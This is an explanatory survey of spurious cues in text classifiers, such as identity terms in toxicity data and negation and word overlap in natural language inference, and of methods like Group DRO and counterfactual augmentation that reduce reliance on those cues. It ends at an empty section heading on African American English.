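# Spurious cues in text classifiers, and invariant learning when group labels are missing or inferred

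## What a spurious cue is and how groups are defined

A spurious cue is a feature of a text that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but is not what the task is about, so the link between feature and label may not hold in other data. A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or toxic and harmless comments. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it may rely on any feature that separates the labels in those examples. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of the director Steven Spielberg's name. Many of his films drew good reviews, so a classifier may treat his name as praise and then misjudge reviews of a bad Spielberg film. Similarly, names of ethnic groups occur often in toxic comments because people harass those groups, so a classifier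 may flag harmless comments that mention them.

Most of the standard experiments on the problem date from 2019 to 2023 and use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or models of similar size. The remedies usually require a record of which training texts contain the cue, and that record is often missing or unreliable.

### Why ordinary training picks up cues

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Take *n* labelled texts, where text *x*ᵢ has label *y*ᵢ, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. ERM selects the classifier *f* with the lowest average loss:

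$$f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

This average does not depend on why a feature predicts the label. Wang and Culotta fitted a logistic regression to film reviews. This model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The surname of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, received a larger weight than the word "failure". Ordinary testing does not reveal such a weight, because the test texts are usually a random sample from the same collection as the training texts. The name therefore predicts the label in the test texts too, and accuracy stays high.

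Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish several ways a cue can come to correlate with the label: label-generated features, confounding and selection bias. A label-generated feature is wording that the label itself produces. For example, a crowd worker asked to write a sentence that contradicts another one may use "never". In confounding, a common cause produces both the cue and the label, as when a news event prompts both mentions of a religion and angry comments. Selection bias arises during data collection. If the collectors are more likely to keep toxic comments about a group than harmless ones, mentions of the group will predict toxicity in their sample even if they do not predict it among comments in general.

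### A worked example

CivilComments is a set of online news comments that crowd workers labelled for toxicity. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) report in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* that about 28% of its comments about Black people were toxic, compared with about 11% of all its comments. If 100 out of 1,000 comments mention Black people, then at these rates 28 of those 100 are toxic and 82 of the other 900 are, for a total of 110.

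Now take two comments that share some mildly hostile wording, *w*, and differ in whether they mention the identity. Suppose that this wording is four times as frequent in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. Writing *a* for the presence or absence of the mention, Bayes' rule gives the odds of toxicity as

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid a, w)}{P(\text{non-toxic} \mid a, w)} = \frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid a)}{P(\text{non-toxic} \mid a)} \times \frac{P(w \mid \text{toxic})}{P(w \mid \text{non-toxic})}$$

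and the last factor is 4.

| | With the mention | Without the mention |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 100 | 900 |
| Toxic comments | 28 | 82 |
| Odds of toxicity | 28/72 ≈ 0.39 | 82/818 ≈ 0.10 |
| Odds given the wording (× 4) | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| Probability of toxicity | 0.61 | 0.29 |

A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags only the comment with the mention. For a comment to exceed that threshold, the rest of its wording has to multiply the odds by about 2.6 with the mention and about 10 without it.

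The multiplication assumes that the mention and the other words are independent given the label. Within both toxic and non-toxic comments, the other wording must be as frequent with the mention as without it. Real comments will often violate this assumption, since a slur tends to appear alongside a mention of the group it insults. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how any trained classifier behaves.

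In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly split the probability of a label into parts for the class, the attribute and the core features that carry the real signal. In the example, the class contributes odds of 110/890, or 0.12. The mention occurs in 25% of toxic comments and 8% of non-toxic ones, so it multiplies these odds by 3.1, nearly as much as the hostile wording, which multiplies them by 4.

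The calculation is sound for these 1,000 comments. Flagging a comment with both the mention and the wording is right 61% of the time, so a classifier that ignores the cue loses some average accuracy, and nothing in ERM discourages using it. But the errors differ by group. The classifier wrongly flags the 39% of comments with both features that are harmless, and it misses the 29% of comments with the same wording and no mention that are toxic. On a forum where comments with the mention are no more toxic than the rest, the correct probability would be 0.29 for both comments, and the flag would be wrong about 71% of the time.

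### Correlation, use and fault

The claim that a classifier relies on a spurious cue has three parts, each of which needs its own evidence: the cue correlates with the label in the data, the classifier uses the cue, and using it is wrong for the task.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Each sentence in the grammar praises or criticizes pizza or sushi. Praise of pizza and criticism of sushi each occur with probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each occur with probability (1 − α)/4. The share of positive sentences among those about pizza is therefore (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.5 it is 75%, although swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If half of the positive sentences and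 half of the negative ones contain a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"), neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one flips it.

Testing whether a classifier uses a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as an invariance test, in which the analyst alters a property they believe is irrelevant to the label. *UNMASK* (2026) applies the test to MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. It identified ten features that correlate with a label, removed them from the texts and measured how the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, changed over three training runs each. The most widespread feature was an overlap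 of more than two words between the sentences, which occurs in 88.5% of the training pairs and is associated with entailment. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 15 percentage points on average. Six features affected both models, and three more, all associated with contradiction, affected only BERT. RoBERTa could have learned those three correlations too but did not come to depend on them, so correlations in the data are not enough to show which cues a model uses.

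A removal test gives a clear result only if removing the feature doesn't change the correct label. For example, removing "never" from a sentence may stop it from contradicting the sentence it is paired with, in which case a good classifier should change its prediction too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that some features that researchers call spurious are irrelevant to the label, while others do affect it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The classifier's mistake with the second kind is relying on the feature without regard to context, so it would be wrong to require that the prediction never respond to the feature.

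Whether a classifier is wrong to use a cue therefore depends on the task. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find why researchers call a correlation spurious. The reasons included failure to generalize to new data (126 papers), irrelevance to the task (104), social or ethical harm (80), and unlikeness to human reasoning (53); a paper could give several. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition, although the standard statistical meaning of "spurious" is "non-causal". Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a judgement about the intended use and rarely a property of the data. Eisenstein reaches a compatible view on technical grounds, arguing that spuriousness has no useful definition without domain knowledge.

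An identity mention can be a spurious cue even when it reliably predicts toxicity. If people harass the same groups on every forum, the mention will keep predicting toxicity, and the objection that it fails to generalize no longer applies. But mentioning a group is not an insult, and a moderation system that treats it as one silences harmless talk about that group.

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and environments

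To measure the damage, researchers divide the examples by whether the cue is present and what the correct label is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of an attribute value and a label. The worked example has four: 28 toxic comments with the mention, 72 non-toxic with it, 82 toxic without it and 818 non-toxic without it. For a set of groups *G*, where group *g* contains *n*_g test examples, worst-group accuracy is

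$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A classifier that labels all 1,000 comments non-toxic has an average accuracy of 89% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Splitting by label matters because accuracy over all 100 comments with the mention would mix two opposite errors, flagging harmless comments and missing toxic ones.

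An environment is a part of the training data in which the cue and the label are correlated to a particular degree. It contains several groups, and their proportions determine the correlation. Within a single group, defined by cue and label, both are constant and so cannot be correlated. Adragna and colleagues suggest internet forums as natural environments. Mentions of other races may predict toxicity strongly on a white supremacist forum and far more weakly on a more welcoming one. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses such differences to seek features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. It requires data divided into environments between which the strength of the cue varies, but it does not require anyone to mark the cue in each text.

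### The CivilComments data

Much of the evidence on spurious cues in text comes from a collection of 1.8 million comments that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Readers had posted the comments under online news articles through the Civil Comments platform. Crowd workers rated each comment on a scale from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic", where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation.

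Only 450,000 of the comments have identity labels. For these, raters answered questions such as which genders or races the comment refers to, choosing from a list that also covered religion, sexual orientation and disability. The labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. The researchers used earlier models to preselect some comments that were likely to mention an identity, so the 450,000 are not a random sample. Of all 1.8 million comments, 8% are toxic. Adragna and colleagues, who worked with the identity-labelled part, report about 11%, and the preselection may explain the difference.

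*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten benchmarks for data that shift between training and use, includes CivilComments-WILDS, which is built from the identity-labelled comments. At least ten raters read each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was toxic and which identities it mentioned. The benchmark has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation (the held-out data on which researchers choose settings) and 133,782 for testing, and all comments on the same article are in the same part. Combining eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) with two labels (toxic and non-toxic) gives 16 groups, though other researchers group the same comments differently. The groups overlap because a comment may mention several identities, and comments that mention none of the eight belong to no group. In the test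 data, the smallest group has 520 toxic comments that mention other religions, and the largest has 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women.

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by ERM and averaged the results over five runs. Average accuracy was 92.2% and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Identity cues don't explain all of that gap. One of the weak groups was toxic comments that mention other religions, where accuracy was 57.4%. The classifier's errors there were toxic comments it labeled non-toxic, whereas an association between identity and toxicity would push it to label them toxic. Toxic comments are a minority in the data, and the classifier did worse on them generally. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally, without using the identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Another model that balanced the two classes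 did show the pattern expected from identity cues. It correctly classified 72.2% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 92.6% of those that mention Christians. Koh and colleagues caution that even this difference may be partly due to noisier labels in some groups.

### What a method may know about the groups

Methods for reducing reliance on a cue use different amounts of information about the groups, and comparing their scores means little unless that information is the same. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets and distinguished three situations by where group labels are available; errors in the labels create a fourth.

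When both the training and validation data have group labels, a method can work on the groups directly. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), for example, minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. At test time, the classifier still receives only the text.

Often only the validation data have group labels. The researcher can then train without them and use worst-group accuracy on the validation data to decide when to stop training or which of several models to keep. This saves a lot of annotation. In CivilComments-WILDS, for example, the validation set is about a sixth the size of the training set. However, a method that needs no group labels for training may still depend on them for these decisions. Yang and colleagues found this dependence among the methods current in 2023.

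If neither the training data nor the validation data has group labels, a method built for groups can fall back on the classes and treat all toxic comments as one group and all non-toxic comments as another. Otherwise it must guess the groups, for instance from a first model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues consider having no group labels the hardest and most realistic situation. About 1.5 million CivilComments examples, which Koh and colleagues left out of their benchmark, have a toxicity label but no identity label.

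Group labels may also be partly wrong, because a model inferred them or because annotators misread the text or disagreed about it. Errors in the training labels put examples in the wrong groups during training, and errors in the validation labels distort the score researchers use to choose a model. Experiments can also assign the same comment to different groups just because they use different cut-offs. CivilComments gives each identity a score between zero and one. Adragna and colleagues counted any score above zero as a mention, whereas Koh and colleagues required a majority, so a comment with a score of 0.2 belongs to the group only in the first experiment. Koh and colleagues also suggest inferring identities for the 1.5 million unlabelled comments and then running Group DRO on them, though the inferred labels would contain errors.

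## Negation words in natural language inference, where groups can be read off the text

Natural language inference is the task of labelling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise entails the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Two standard data sets are SNLI (2015), built on photo captions, and MultiNLI (2018), which covers more varied genres. In both, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and each worker made up one hypothesis per label for a given premise.

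Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argue that this procedure left traces of the label in the wording. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker contradicted it by writing that she is "not taking money" for them. The neutral hypothesis added a purpose, providing for her family. Workers often wrote entailments by making the premise vaguer, which the instructions may have encouraged. The sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI. The strongest signs of contradiction included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".

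To measure these traces, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MultiNLI's, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction in MultiNLI occurs in at most 7.6% of contradictions, so the classifier must combine many weak cues.

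A hypothesis-only score reveals cues in the data, but it doesn't show that classifiers that read both sentences use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test pairs into those that fastText got right and those it got wrong. On MultiNLI, the best of three full classifiers scored 87.6% on the pairs fastText got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong. Reliance on the cues would produce this gap, but so would a difference in difficulty, since a contradiction with obvious wording may also be easier to recognize by comparing the two sentences.

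Filtering the data is also difficult, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and makes it a cue for those labels.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Entailment has its own cue, word overlap with the premise, because deleting words from the premise is an easy way to write a hypothesis that follows from it. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set, HANS, to find out whether classifiers predict entailment from such overlap alone.

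HANS covers three versions of the shortcut. With the broadest, a classifier accepts any hypothesis made of the premise's words, so it would infer "The lawyer called the judge" from "The judge called the lawyer". With a narrower version, it accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". With the narrowest, it accepts any complete grammatical unit, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by rejecting odd hypotheses.

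They then tested a BERT model on HANS. The model had been trained on MultiNLI and scored 84% there. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

| Version of the shortcut | BERT's accuracy where entailment is correct | BERT's accuracy where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Any words of the premise | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

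Three older classifiers scored no more than 11% on any part of HANS where the correct label was non-entailment. Difficulty can't explain such a lopsided result. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they were about equally accurate on both labels, with 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right.

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support its broadest version and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can learn to treat the negation in such pairs as a sign of contradiction and still treat overlap as entailment everywhere else.

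When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100%, after rounding, on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy barely changed. The architecture could therefore learn the distinctions. But the improvement did not always extend to templates they left out of the added data. On one omitted kind of non-entailment, BERT's accuracy rose from 1% to 93%. On entailed hypotheses whose premise was a passive sentence, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the added data still contained passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses.

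### The six groups in MultiNLI

A program can assign each pair to a group by searching the hypothesis for negation words. Sagawa and colleagues used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Combining the presence or absence of these words with the three labels gives six groups. Because the labels of MultiNLI's official test set are private, they pooled the public data and split it again. They set aside half for validation and testing so that the rare groups would have enough pairs to measure.

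Their training set has 206,175 pairs. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained BERT by ERM on this version of the data and reported the accuracies below in *Just Train Twice*. The neutral count is an estimate based on their figure of 1.0% for that group's share of the training set.

| Correct label | Training pairs with a listed word | Accuracy with a listed word | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
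| Contradiction | 11,158 | 94.5% | 77.0% |
| Neutral | about 2,000 | 67.9% | 81.8% |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 80.4% | 86.1% |

About 76% of the pairs with a listed word are contradictions. BERT is more accurate on contradictions when a listed word is present and less accurate on the other two labels, as one would expect if it treated negation as a sign of contradiction. Pairs with a listed word make up only about 7% of the training data, so these errors hardly affect average accuracy, which was 82.4%.

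BERT did worst on neutral pairs with negation, even though entailments with negation are rarer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) also reports that neutral pairs with negation tend to be the worst group for standard models. One possible reason is that neutral pairs are easier than entailments to confuse with contradictions. McCoy and colleagues merged the neutral and contradiction labels in HANS because the boundary between them was often unclear.

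The groups are known because a rule assigns them, but the rule measures negation only roughly. Its list of four words omits "not", and Liu and colleagues' example of a contradiction with negation, "Neither Vrenna nor myself have ever fought him", contains none of the four. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, used 17 words, including "not", "neither" and "failed". Neutral pairs with negation were still the worst group for BERT, at 72.0%. Chen and colleagues also used a larger training set, so the difference from 67.9% can't be attributed to the list alone.

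They found the same cue in FEVER, a data set in which a classifier judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided. In the training set, 86.3% of claims with a negation word are refuted. BERT correctly classified only 48.6% of supported claims that contained one. Later work with language models has rediscovered such cues without a word list.

### Group DRO

Since the groups are known, training can target them directly. ERM weights each group by its size, so neutral pairs with negation make up about 1% of its objective. If *L*_g(θ) is the average training loss on group *g* for a network with parameters θ, Group DRO instead solves

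$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g \in G} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive this objective from a broader goal, good performance on any mixture of the groups. If future data contain group *g* in proportion *q*_g, the expected loss is the sum of *q*_g *L*_g(θ) over the groups. This sum is linear in the proportions, so it is largest when all the data come from the group with the highest loss. A classifier that limits the worst group's loss therefore limits the loss on every mixture. This guarantee does not cover changes within a group, such as an increase in misleading overlaps like those in HANS.

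Switching at every step to whichever group is currently worst makes training unstable. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts its attention gradually. It keeps a weight *q*_g for each group, all equal at the start. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it and computes the loss ℓ. It then updates the group's weight and the network:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \quad \text{then rescale all weights to sum to 1}$$

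$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \, \nabla_\theta \ell$$

The constants η_q and η_θ set the step sizes. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as a game in which one player changes the weights to raise the loss and the other changes the network to lower it.

Suppose that one of six groups has a constant loss of 1.0, the other five have a constant loss of 0.3, and η_q is 0.01, the default. After 100 updates per group, the first group's weight is about 2.0 (*e*^0.7) times that of each other group, or 29% of the total. After 500 updates per group, it is 87% of the total. In actual training, the growing weight leads the network to reduce that group's loss, and the weight stops growing relative to the others once the losses are equal.

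This objective had almost no effect when Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). By then the network had nearly memorized every group, including the rare ones. When the loss is close to zero in every group, so is the maximum, and a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for Group DRO. The remaining errors occur on new texts, which the training loss does not measure.

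| Training | Worst-group accuracy, training data | Worst-group accuracy, test data | Average accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 epochs | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| ERM, 3 epochs | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, meaning any measure that keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Some training errors then remain, and the choice of objective determines which groups they fall on. For image classifiers, Sagawa and colleagues achieved this with a large penalty on the size of the network's parameters. For BERT on MultiNLI, none of the seven penalty strengths they tried helped, but stopping training after three epochs did.

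In their final comparison, they also used worst-group validation accuracy to tune ERM and choose when to stop training. ERM reached 66.4% accuracy on the worst group and Group DRO reached 77.7%, though Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The standard deviations for worst-group accuracy were 1.6 and 1.4 points, respectively, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the test sample.

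Sampling all six groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below that of ERM. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO. But neural network losses are not convex, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which every choice of fixed weights leaves one point with a loss of 1.0, even though another solution keeps both losses at or below 0.6.

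Wu and colleagues object that no kind of reweighting, including Group DRO's, can increase the number of distinct examples in a rare group. Giving the 1,521 entailments with negation more weight adds no new pairs. In an experiment on film reviews with an artificial cue, worst-group accuracy improved when Wu and colleagues synthesized more examples for the rare group.

### Product-of-experts training

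Product-of-experts training needs no group label for any training example, but the researcher must guess where the cue lies. The first step is to train a bias-only model, which can use the cue and little else. For negation words, this can be a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. It assigns a probability *b*(*y*) to each label *y*. The researcher then freezes it and trains the main model, which sees both sentences and assigns probabilities *m*(*y*). The loss applies to their normalized product:

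$$p(y) = \frac{b(y)\, m(y)}{\sum_k b(k)\, m(k)}$$

Only the main model makes predictions after training.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model starts with one third for each label, so the normalized product is also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The gradient that raises the main model's score for the correct label has size 1 − *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the product's probability for that label. This is 0.2 if the pair is a contradiction and 0.9 if it is neutral, compared with 0.67 in both cases under ordinary training. Because the bias-only model already accounts for the link between "never" and contradiction, the main model gets little training signal to learn it and learns mostly from pairs that break the pattern.

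*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) discounts the hypothesis in a related way. Its objective is to predict the premise *P* from the hypothesis *H* and the label *y*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) + \log p(P \mid H) - \log p(y \mid H)$$

The method treats the middle term as a constant. The last term penalizes the model when the hypothesis alone predicts the label. To estimate this term, the method attaches a hypothesis-only classifier to the encoder, the part of the network that turns the hypothesis into numbers. It then reverses that classifier's gradient at the encoder, which trains the encoder to keep less information about the label.

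Both approaches depend on the choice of the limited model. A hypothesis-only model cannot learn the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests, because overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. It may also learn legitimate knowledge along with shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues note that the easy pairs contain real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Negation raises the same difficulty, because removing "never" from a hypothesis changes its meaning.

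### Whether negation is a spurious feature

The premise "The shop never opens on Sundays" entails "The shop never opens on Sunday mornings". Deleting "never" from the hypothesis turns the pair into a contradiction, even though the cue links negation with contradiction. A classifier that ignored negation would treat the two hypotheses alike and get at least one wrong.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, including the one between negation and contradiction. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. For two labels, this means that *P*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ. The word "amazing" may be more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence, because the word can also occur in sarcasm or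 after a negation. On this view, a data set that tests understanding should contain "amazing" equally often in positive and negative texts.

They also model how data sets depart from this standard. Imagine a writer who draws examples from a balanced pool and, whenever a feature appears with the less expected label, discards the example with probability *r*. Among examples with the feature, the writer keeps all of one label and a fraction 1 − *r* of the other, so the expected label's share becomes

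$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

At *r* = 0.5 the share is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test each word by comparing its observed label share with the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI. With a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a word that occurs 100 times needs a share of about 57% to be flagged, but one that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test flags ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which appear in neutral examples more often than chance predicts.

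These small imbalances appear to affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words that the test flagged most strongly than for words with low scores. On RTE, a different inference data set, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Single-word inputs are far from anything in the training data, so these figures are weak evidence about behaviour on real sentences.

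In reply, Eisenstein objects that this definition treats all correlations between words and labels alike. A causal account separates words that influence the label from words that merely accompany it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses necessity and sufficiency to distinguish irrelevant features from those that affect the label. Punctuation in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for its sentiment, while negation is necessary in many sentences but never sufficient.

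The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. Gardner and colleagues call the correlation spurious but do not ask a classifier to ignore the word. Their definition allows a word to matter in combination with others, and they accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately. The disagreement matters more when researchers judge a remedy. Some have found that a network still encodes a spurious feature after training meant to reduce reliance on it. This could indicate failure if the feature is punctuation, but *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* would lead one to expect it for negation, since the network needs the information to classify correctly. Group DRO suits negation in this respect, because it penalizes errors on neutral and entailed pairs that contain "never" without requiring the network to discard the word.

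## Dialect and identity terms in toxicity data, where the labels are biased too

Toxicity data contain two kinds of demographic cue. Identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", show whom a comment mentions, and dialect reflects how its author writes. A program can find identity terms with a word list, much as it finds negation in MultiNLI. Dialect shows in spelling, grammar and vocabulary together, so researchers usually infer it with a statistical model. Annotators may also mistake harmless dialect for abuse and give the classifier wrong labels to learn from, a problem that negation does not raise.

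### Template tests for identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier for comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, nearly 60% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

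Ordinary test data contain few examples of any one identity term, so Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences from templates. They inserted about 50 terms into harmless frames ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all ___"), with half of the sentences toxic. Since every term appears in the same frames, a difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms. The researchers added up these differences. If FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPR_t is the same rate for sentences with term *t*, the measure is

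$$\sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

To correct this, they added harmless examples of the terms with the most lopsided data. They took passages from Wikipedia articles until texts containing each term were no more likely to be toxic than texts overall. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed the Wikipedia passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They added 4,620 passages to 127,820 comments, and trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

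The sum of differences was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the model with the chosen passages. With about 50 terms, the sum for a single training run cannot exceed 50, so the totals presumably cover all ten runs of each model. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 0.15 to 0.11. Extra text alone does not explain the drop, because the control did not improve. On ordinary comments, the AUC (the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one) hardly changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959. But most of the difference between terms remained, and the template sentences are much simpler than real comments.

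### Swapping one identity for another

An identity-swap test is an invariance test that replaces one identity term with another. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that a baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

Garg and colleagues compared three ways of reducing such gaps. "Blindness" replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped and the labels unchanged. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a swap changes the score:

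$$\sum_{x} \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \left| g(x) - g(x') \right|$$

Here *x*′ is a copy of comment *x* with a randomly chosen replacement term, and *g* is the logit, the classifier's output before it becomes a probability. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so a pair with these scores would add about 7.8λ to the loss.

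They trained small neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, ten times for each method, using 35 identity terms and holding out others. They measured how much the score changed on average when they swapped identity terms in short, harmless comments from another forum. The last column below gives the average difference between identities in the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught.

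| Method | Change in score, training terms | Change in score, held-out terms | Difference in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 |

The near-zero gaps apply only to terms on the training list. Even the strongest penalty reduced the gap on held-out terms by only about a sixth, so someone still has to foresee which identities matter. Two sentences can also get equal scores that are both wrong. Blindness, which replaces identity terms with a placeholder, scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61 because the model had learned to associate the placeholder with toxicity. Logit pairing gave both sentences 0.14.

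Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but the methods that closed the gap also missed more toxic comments that mention an identity. Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the label, as when "That's so gay", a common insult, becomes "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught and the model with λ = 5 missed, and judged that a swap should change the label in 27 of them. The λ = 5 model caught only 20 that the baseline missed. The team also tried applying the penalty to harmless comments alone, but the network still learned to treat the identity terms as nearly interchangeable, even in toxic comments.

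A later approach removes information about which identity a comment mentions but keeps the information that it mentions one. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, trained BERT on 100,000 CivilComments examples, reversing the gradients from classifiers that tried to predict the specific identity. The F1 score for toxicity detection, which combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.64 with and without the correction. Masking 751 words associated with identities lowered it to 0.55. Schäfer and colleagues also report better generalization to targets absent from the training data.

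### African American English in tweets

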